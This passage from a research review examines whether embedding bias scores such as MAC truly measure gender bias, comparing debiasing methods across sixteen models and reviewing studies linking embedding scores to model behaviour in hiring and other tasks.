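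One comparison shows how much each change contributed. The gender MAC started at 0.390. The original matrix method raised it to 0.623, and the same method with Adam, a different training algorithm, raised it to 0.799. A network reached 0.893 with SGD, a simpler algorithm, and 0.982 with Adam.

The rise in MAC from 0.623 to 0.799 complicates the comparison between the matrix and the network. With a matrix, the problem has a single best set of similarities between words, provided that the vectors fill the whole space. Two training algorithms that both found this set would produce the same MAC, so at least one must have stopped before reaching it. Some of the network's advantage over the matrix could therefore come from better training rather than from its shape.

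### Results for sixteen models

Rakshit et al. report gender MAC for sixteen models, from BERT-base to Gemma 2 9B. The parameter counts below are nominal. The last three columns give MAC before debiasing, after the matrix method and after the network. Dashes mark unreported values.

| Model | Width $d$ | Parameters (billions) | Blocks | Original | Matrix | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.179 | 0.922 |
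| BERT-base | 768 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.243 | 0.408 | 0.921 |
| BGE-base | 768 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.447 | 0.880 | 0.966 |
| BERT-large | 1,024 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.324 | 0.734 | 0.917 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.408 | 0.881 | 0.921 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.497 | 0.910 | 0.945 |
| Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 2 | 2 | 0.056 | – | 0.847 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 2,048 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.342 | – | 0.935 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 2 | 2 | 0.460 | – | 0.894 |
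| Mamba 2.8B | 2,560 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.101 | – | 0.919 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 7 | 2 | 0.540 | 0.160 | 0.908 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 9 | – | 0.502 | – | 0.915 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 7 | 3 | 0.469 | – | 0.950 |
| GritLM-7B | 4,096 | 7 | 3 | 0.380 | – | 0.905 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 8 | – | 0.254 | – | 0.939 |
| SFR-Embedding-2 | 4,096 | 7 | 3 | 0.388 | – | 0.906 |

Vector width is only weakly related to a model's MAC before debiasing. The three models with 768 dimensions have original MACs of 0.025, 0.243 and 0.447, which span most of the table's range. Across all sixteen models, original MAC has a correlation of 0.27 with width and 0.36 with parameter count. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.50 for sixteen points.

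Models within a family show no consistent trend either. The larger model has the higher original MAC in BERT, Gemma and Gemma 2, and the lower one in BGE and Mamba. From the smaller model to the larger, MAC rises from 0.056 to 0.540 in Gemma and falls from 0.342 to 0.101 in Mamba. The larger model is also wider in all five families, so even a consistent trend wouldn't have shown whether size or width was responsible.

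### Where the matrix method fails

The matrix method's results are the best evidence that vector width limits debiasing. The method raised MAC in all six models with up to 1,600 dimensions, but lowered it from 0.540 to 0.160 in Gemma 7B, which has 3,072. The nine models without a value for the matrix method all have at least 2,048 dimensions.

A test that doesn't use MAC also shows that the matrix method damaged Gemma 7B's vectors. Rakshit et al. trained classifiers on the vectors to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Accuracy was 67.5% with the original vectors and fell to 54.4% after the matrix method, not far above guessing. After the network, it was 69.1%.

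If width had caused this failure, though, the widest models should have lost at least as much accuracy. The matrix method lowered sentiment accuracy by 7.0 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. In the two models with 4,096 dimensions, it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points (GritLM-7B) and raised it by 1.0 point (SFR-Embedding-2). Some other property of the Gemma models may make the method unstable, such as unusually long vectors, which would change the balance between the two terms.

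The matrix method's StereoSet results on wide models are also odd. Rakshit et al. computed these scores from vectors, and for eight of the nine models without a MAC value, the score after debiasing was between 19 and 26, far below the neutral 50. Taken literally, this means the anti-stereotype scored higher than the stereotype about 74% to 81% of the time. A calculation error seems more likely than such a strong reversal in eight models. An error would be consistent with the matrix method becoming unreliable in wide vectors, but the cause is hard to determine without the original scores or the missing MAC values.

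Below 2,048 dimensions, width doesn't predict how well the matrix method works. It raised MAC by 0.433 in BGE-base but by only 0.154 in RoBERTa-base, which has the same width. It also worked much better in BERT-large than in the narrower BERT-base.

### Whether the network results support the width limits

After debiasing with the network, all sixteen scores lie between 0.847 and 0.966. Their correlation is −0.14 with width and −0.05 with parameter count, so neither seems to affect debiasing. But Rakshit et al. adjusted the network to each width, and successful adjustment would produce similar scores even if wide vectors were much harder to debias.

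Other training settings changed along with depth. Networks for vectors of up to 1,600 dimensions trained in batches of 2,048 words, and those for wider vectors in batches of 1,024. The number of passes through the data rose from 100 at 768 dimensions to 300 at 4,096. For a vocabulary of the same size, the networks for the widest vectors therefore got six times as many updates as those at 768 dimensions. The networks for two of the wide models also had a lower learning rate, which controls the size of each update. If each layer is as wide as the vectors, the network's parameter count grows with the square of the width, even when the number of blocks stays the same. Any of these changes might have helped, so the table can't show whether the additional blocks were necessary.

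The settings don't follow the stated limits closely either. The network for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, used one block, and those for Gemma 2 2B, Mamba 2.8B and Gemma 7B, which all have more than 2,048, used two. Yet these four models reached between 0.894 and 0.945, well within the range of the others. If those scores count as success, the limits are too strict. Taken literally, the limits only describe what each network can handle, so a shallower network that succeeds on wider vectors doesn't contradict them, but it does weaken the idea that depth has to grow with width. The learning rates also differ from the advice, which is to use 0.001 to 0.01 for narrow vectors, while the networks for all the 768-dimensional models used 0.00005.

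Gemma 2B and Mamba 1.4B have the same width, and their networks had the same depth, batch size, learning rate and number of passes. They still finished 0.088 apart, at 0.847 and 0.935. This difference is about three quarters of the table's full range, so chance or model properties other than width can produce most of the variation that remains.

Small differences between models also mean little because some scores differ between the paper's tables. After the network is applied, SFR-Embedding-2 scores 0.906 in the full list but 0.971 in the summary, and RoBERTa-base scores 0.922 and 0.890. BERT-large starts at 0.324 in one table and 0.343 in the other. The summary also repeats GPT-2 XL's three gender values as its race values.

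Width and size are hard to separate in these models because they correlate at about 0.95. In only a few pairs is the wider model the smaller one. Mamba 1.4B is wider than GPT-2 XL but slightly smaller, and Llama 3 8B is wider than Gemma 2 9B but smaller. The models in each pair also come from different families and were trained on different text, so any difference between them could have many causes.

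### What a rise in MAC means

All of this assumes that a higher MAC means less gender bias, but the original scores give a strong reason to doubt that. Rakshit et al. also computed MAC for race, using different word lists, and the gender and race scores have a correlation of 0.99 across the fifteen of sixteen models that have both. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 0.254 for gender and 0.252 for race, and Gemma 7B has 0.540 and 0.546. RoBERTa-base has 0.025 for gender, race and religion.

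MAC probably mainly measures how close together a model's vectors lie in general. That would explain why the gender and racial bias scores rise and fall together so closely across models from half a dozen developers, which the stereotypes themselves are unlikely to do. RoBERTa-base's score of 0.025 means an average cosine of 0.975, which is what the earlier toy model of a shared component gives for unrelated words.

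In the same toy model, removing gender could account for only a small part of the rise in MAC. Each word's vector has a shared part of squared length 39 and its own part of length 1, so the word's own part contributes at most 1/40 to any cosine. Deleting an occupation's gender component can therefore raise MAC by at most 0.025. The network raised RoBERTa-base's MAC by 0.897, about 36 times as much. Real vectors are less regular than those in the toy model, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

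The network must have moved occupation words away from both male and female words. This also conflicts with the first goal of soft debiasing, which is to preserve the inner products between vectors. If all inner products stayed the same, including each vector's product with itself, the cosines would not change. In RoBERTa-base, a large rise in MAC therefore partly measures how far the network departed from that goal.

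Subtracting the average vector alone could have a similar effect. In the toy model, removing the shared part raises MAC 40-fold, which looks like successful debiasing, but it also raises direct bias more than sixfold. A method could make occupations more polarised by gender and still greatly improve MAC.

In the extreme case, replacing every vector with random numbers would bring MAC close to 1, since random vectors are nearly at right angles. Rakshit et al. list 25 occupations in their gender word sets, so with just one male and one female word, MAC averages 50 cosines. At 768 dimensions, that average would nearly always fall between 0.99 and 1.01, which is better than any of the sixteen network results. The vectors would be useless, but StereoSet wouldn't reveal this either, because random vectors would produce the stereotyped choice about half the time, for a score near 50.

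After gender debiasing, the accuracy of the sentiment classifiers stayed within about three percentage points of the original for every model with a reported result, so the vectors kept much of their information. But this doesn't show that debiasing preserved the cosine similarities between vectors, because a classifier can learn to use vectors whose cosines have changed completely. Sentiment is also only a small part of what word vectors contain.

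MAC may also overstate the success of methods other than DeepSoftDebias. In the summary table, SentenceDebias raised RoBERTa-base's gender MAC from 0.025 to 0.325, and INLP raised it to 0.624. Removing a direction that encoded only gender would be very unlikely to change MAC this much, so the directions these methods removed probably included some of what all the vectors have in common.

### Tests of MAC against other evidence

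In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder and colleagues tested MAC on versions of BERT whose bias they had set. They assigned each of 258 occupations a probability of appearing with a male pronoun and inserted the occupations into 30 template sentences, such as one about enjoying "his" or "her" lunch. They then trained BERT to fill in the pronouns, varying the probabilities to produce 330 models, and analysed those whose predictions for new sentences showed the intended bias.

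For each model, Schröder and colleagues compared the scores of individual occupations with the bias in the training sentences. The average correlation was around 0.4 for WEAT's single-word association, around 0.1 for direct bias and around 0 for MAC, so MAC contained essentially no information about the bias that BERT had just learned. WEAT isn't fully reliable either, because its result varied a lot between models. Schröder and colleagues recommend not using MAC at all, partly because it can indicate bias when vectors are merely close together.

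Small p-values don't make MAC a reliable measure of bias. Manzini and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 in a trillion for the change after soft gender debiasing, but they tested only whether the average distances changed, and a uniform shift of all the vectors would easily give a significant result. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak add that the test treats averages as individual observations, which hides the variation between words and makes results look more certain than they are. They simulated this problem for WEAT by drawing similarities at random from a single distribution, with no bias present. About 38% of the simulations gave an effect size at least as extreme as the 1.27 in their example. They expect the same problem with MAC because it averages in the same way.

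Which debiasing method appears to work can also depend on the bias measure. *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (2020) compared ways of removing religious bias from static embeddings. Hard debiasing got the best WEAT scores but poor MAC scores, and it made MAC worse on one set of vectors, ConceptNet. The paper suggests that hard debiasing may have introduced a new bias that only MAC detects. Given how MAC works, the vectors may equally well have moved closer together for reasons unrelated to religion. Either way, conclusions about what makes debiasing succeed could depend on the score used.

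### An experiment that could separate width from size

No one seems to have independently replicated the width limits. A good test would change only the width of the vectors. One could add 3,328 zeros to the end of each BERT-base vector, then rotate the whole space at random so that the values spread over all 4,096 coordinates. This leaves every length and cosine unchanged, along with polarity, WEAT and MAC. If one block is enough for the original vectors but the padded ones need three, the number of coordinates itself makes debiasing harder. If one block works equally well for both, any greater difficulty with wide models must come from something else, such as the number of directions in which their vectors vary.

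A researcher could test the effect of model size using the small BERT models that Turc and colleagues trained. Those with a width of 512 have between 2 and 12 layers, so they differ in parameter count but produce vectors of the same length. The researcher would debias each model's vectors with one, two and three blocks, giving every network the same number of updates and choosing its learning rate by the same procedure. If parameter count matters because it changes the vectors, the results should vary with the number of layers.

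Each combination of vector width and model size needs several runs. When Schröder and colleagues trained five BERT models with the same intended bias, the spread of direct bias scores across occupations differed by about 31% between models, compared with 12% for SAME, the score they propose as a replacement. SAME is the average absolute cosine between the tested vectors and the difference between the average male and average female vectors, so it works like direct bias without the principal component analysis. It would be a better outcome measure than MAC if the researcher subtracts the average vector both before and after debiasing. A gender classifier tested on held-out words would show whether debiasing had removed gender information, and a comparison with human similarity ratings would show whether other information remained.

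The experiment also needs a control. The researcher could train the network in the same way with a false "gender direction", computed from pairs of unrelated words such as "table" and "river". If the gender MAC rises as much as it does with the real direction, the rise is unrelated to gender.

A simpler check, which requires no training, would be to subtract each of the sixteen models' average vector from that model's vectors and recompute MAC. This would take minutes. If RoBERTa-base went from 0.025 to around 0.9, subtracting the average could explain the largest improvement in the table without a deep network or any removal of gender.

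## Whether embedding scores predict model behaviour

Subtracting an average vector can change a bias score without changing anything a model has learned. We can also test whether a score reflects learned stereotypes by looking at the model's behaviour. If a larger model's vectors score higher because it has learned more stereotypes, the difference should show up in some behaviour, such as which pronouns or job applicants it chooses. A difference that comes from the geometry of the vectors need not affect behaviour at all.

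In the toy model of a shared component, two search engines could have very different gender scores and return identical results. Suppose a search engine ranks CVs by their cosine with a query, and the own parts of two CVs have similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the query. Adding a shared part with squared length 39 turns these into cosines of 0.990 and 0.985. The order stays the same, and would for any number of CVs, because $(M+x\cdot y)/(M+1)$ always rises with $x\cdot y$, but MAC falls by a factor of 40.

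A weak correlation between vector scores and behaviour doesn't prove that the scores are artefacts. Behaviour also depends on the prompt and on the examples used to train the model on its task, and either can mask a real association. Measurement error also weakens correlations. If repeated measurements of a vector score correlate at 0.5 and those of a behaviour at 0.8, a perfect correlation between the two would be measured as only $\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}$, or about 0.63.

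Studies also differ in what they correlate. Some compare occupations within one model to see whether the most gendered ones get the most unequal treatment. Settling the dispute about size requires comparing different models to see whether those with higher scores behave in a more biased way.

### Static embeddings in two tasks

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier work that had confirmed a link between bias scores for embeddings and bias in the systems that use them. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, measured WEAT effect sizes, and used the vectors in systems for coreference resolution (working out whom a word such as "she" refers to) and for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. To get a range of scores, they made the vectors more or less biased by dropping selected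 sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart.

Across hundreds of models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in task performance that held for every task and language. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but absent with fastText. For English hate speech, the two ways of altering the vectors gave opposite trends in recall, the share of hateful tweets the system caught. They concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. They did not vary the width of the vectors.

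Part of the mismatch arose because WEAT and the tasks measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT words taken from the task data. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even when vectors had a WEAT score of 0, there was a gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

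The choice of data can also make a correlation disappear. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with task bias when both were computed on the same dataset. When the measure was computed on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in task bias. Perhaps internal scores predict behaviour only for the words and sentences they cover. The original correlation could also have come from quirks of the shared dataset.

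### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether a bias score predicts the behaviour of RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies without pronouns. For each of 28 occupations, they calculated the ratio between the shares of women's and men's biographies that the model classified correctly. This ratio correlated at 0.43 with the model's log-probability bias score before fine-tuning, so the score explained about 18% of the variation in the ratio.

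The fine-tuning data explained much more. A 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio, while a 0.3 change in the log-probability score was associated with only a 0.5% change. Steed and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model that started with random parameters instead of pretrained ones. Its gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model, so the biographies alone can produce nearly the whole pattern. Yet balancing the number of men and women in each occupation barely changed the gaps, perhaps because the biographies still described men and women differently. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) likewise attributed disagreements between internal and task scores to biases in both the examples and their labels.

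When Steed and colleagues applied SentenceDebias before fine-tuning, the log-probability score fell, but the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, object that this score is a poor check on SentenceDebias, which changes a model's output vectors but not its inner layers. They tested three debiasing methods with several measures. These are their results for BERT-large, with biographies from 14 occupations as the task:

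| Debiasing method | WEAT-type effect size | Log-probability score | Probe accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Change after gender swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| SentenceDebias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Pretraining on gender-swapped text | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.132 | 0.047 |

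Context-debias retrains the model so that the vectors of words such as "nurse" lie at right angles to those of gendered words. It reduced the effect size by 84% but increased the log-probability score. The probe was trained to separate gendered words and then used to predict the stereotypical gender of words such as "nurse" and "engineer", so an accuracy of 50% would mean no stereotype. None of the methods changed the gap between men's and women's biographies by more than 0.005, well within the margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03.

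The last column measures how much the model's predictions changed when Tokpo and colleagues swapped the gendered words in a biography. SentenceDebias nearly eliminated this change because it removes gender from the vector that the classifier reads. But the classifier still did better on one gender's biographies, probably because men's and women's biographies also differ in other words. Whether debiasing carries over to a task can therefore depend on which behaviour one tests.

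The same experiment on ALBERT-large gives a rough comparison of model sizes. ALBERT-large and BERT-large both have a width of 1,024, but ALBERT-large has about 18 million parameters to BERT-large's 340 million because it reuses the same parameters in every layer. Before debiasing, ALBERT-large's effect size (1.715) and gap in true positive rates (0.138) were almost the same as BERT-large's, but its log-probability score was a third lower. The two models were trained differently, so this is only weak evidence that parameter count matters little here.

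Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) reported a more encouraging result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They found that reducing bias during an earlier round of fine-tuning can also reduce it in later tasks. Their approach retrains the model on a task instead of only removing a direction from its vectors.

### Prompted models of different sizes

Most people now use language models by prompting them, without fine-tuning. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave four models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun meant. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it with "he" than with "she", first using the model's next-word probabilities and then using its answers to prompts. Within every model, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94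 or more across occupations.

Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure both times, which avoids the mismatches of earlier studies. But both results come from predictions, so the high correlation doesn't show that vector scores would predict the answers. These are the average differences for each model, ignoring their direction:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Next-word probabilities | Prompt with three examples |
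|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Falcon | 40 | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 22.0% | 11.2% |

Across the four models, the two columns correlate at 0.85, which is not significant with so few points. Without the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation is slightly negative. High correlations within models therefore don't guarantee that a score can rank models by how biased they are.

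The larger Llama model was less biased on both measures. The difference was greatest for ambiguous sentences in prompts without examples, where bias was 48.7% in the smaller model and 17.1% in the larger. This seems to conflict with Tal and colleagues' finding that larger models follow stereotypes more closely when a prompt contains no other clue. But some of the example prompts in this study treat "Unknown" as the right answer to an ambiguous sentence, and the larger model may simply have been more likely to give that answer.

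Training the models to follow instructions changed the amount of bias more than how it varied across occupations. In Mistral, the average next-word bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1%, but the occupations' biases before and after training had a correlation of 0.99. Prompts could have a much larger effect. Adding statements that reversed the stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men, made the correlation between next-word bias and answers negative in the Llama models (−0.62 in the smaller and −0.80 in the larger), while in Falcon it stayed at 0.87. The prompt did not change any parameters, so the Llama models still contained the associations that their answers contradicted.

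### Associations and hiring decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found that bias in chat models' decisions correlated more closely with the associations the models expressed when prompted than with an embedding score. But the embeddings came from a separate model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, so the chat models' own vectors might have predicted the decisions better.

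That embedding model was also the only one of the five in Chuthamsatid and colleagues' tests that associated most words with women, so a different choice could have given a different correlation.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames and social class. When the models had to guess status, they assigned upper-class surnames a probability of high status up to 62 percentage points higher than common surnames. But the surnames made almost no difference when the models scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid.

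The correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but with eight models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Nearly all the decision effects were also close to zero, which left little variation to predict. The study concerns class rather than gender, and it measured associations through prompts rather than vectors. It still shows that a model can have a strong association that does not affect its decisions when better evidence is available.

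In studies of gender bias, language models' hiring decisions often favour women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 models approved male and female candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, while ten of the other twelve favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, had the largest gap, but GPT-5.4-mini, also small for its family, had no significant gap.

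*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found higher scores for women in a Japanese setting, and the difference was significant in four of five models. One of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had shown no gap in the other study. Behaviour changes from one hiring test to another, so it is not a fixed standard for checking vector scores.

These results are compatible with gender stereotypes in the model's embeddings. A model can associate engineering with men and still rate a female engineer's application higher, especially if its developers trained it to avoid discrimination. Its gender score would measure the association but could not predict which candidate it would favour.

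### Hidden associations or poor stand-ins for harm

One interpretation of such mismatches is that vectors contain associations that don't show up in outputs. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) showed models pictures of faceless people at work. When required to name a gender, the models tended to answer "male", even for occupations that their internal representations linked with women. The paper argues that the representations still matter because image search and hiring tools may use them without having the model generate an answer.

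Refusals can also hide associations. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of gender associations with places, found that GPT-4 declined to answer about a quarter of the prompts but answered the rest consistently. The paper suggests that safety training may suppress the expression of bias without removing the associations. Refusals alone cannot establish that, since a model without the associations could also refuse.

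Abdullah X provides better evidence by testing the same models both ways. Four of the eight models declined to infer status from a surname whenever they had the option. But when they had to give probabilities, all four assigned higher status to upper-class surnames than to other, equally unfamiliar surnames.

The opposing view is that vector scores are unreliable measures of harm, whatever they reveal about a model. The fine-tuning experiments support this view, since large changes in the scores barely changed the task gaps, and a model with no pretraining developed nearly the same gaps. Defending the scores by appealing to hidden associations works only if the defence also predicts when those associations will reappear, because otherwise it would be compatible with any behaviour.

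Both views can be right, because what a model has learned and what harm it does in a particular task are different questions. The dispute about size is mainly about what models have learned. None of these studies measured gender bias in both the vectors and the answers of several sizes of one model family, so they cannot show whether a difference in vector scores between sizes also appears in behaviour. Predictions and task results can move in opposite directions, as negative sentiment and false positives did in the BERT models that Ali and colleagues trained.

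### When the vectors produce the ranking

Yadav points out that in a hiring search that ranks candidates by cosine similarity, a biased embedding can push qualified people down the list before any other rule applies. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) tested this by searching for masculine and feminine forms of the same job titles. The order of the top results differed noticeably, and the size of the difference varied by model and language.

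*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) found that gendered wording changed results more in French, Spanish and German than in English or Dutch. Some of this difference may reflect grammar more than stereotypes, since those three languages mark gender on many more words. Larger models did not consistently produce better rankings.

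In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, a classifier identified gender from embeddings of synthetic CVs stripped of names, pronouns and titles. Its accuracy was 76.6% with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 77.4% with BERT-base and 80.2% with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The larger OpenAI model also produces longer vectors than the smaller one, so the difference between the two could come from either model size or embedding dimension.

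The study then trained hiring models on deliberately gender-biased scores, because real hiring records are likely to contain such bias. A hiring model could use the remaining gender information to reproduce that bias.
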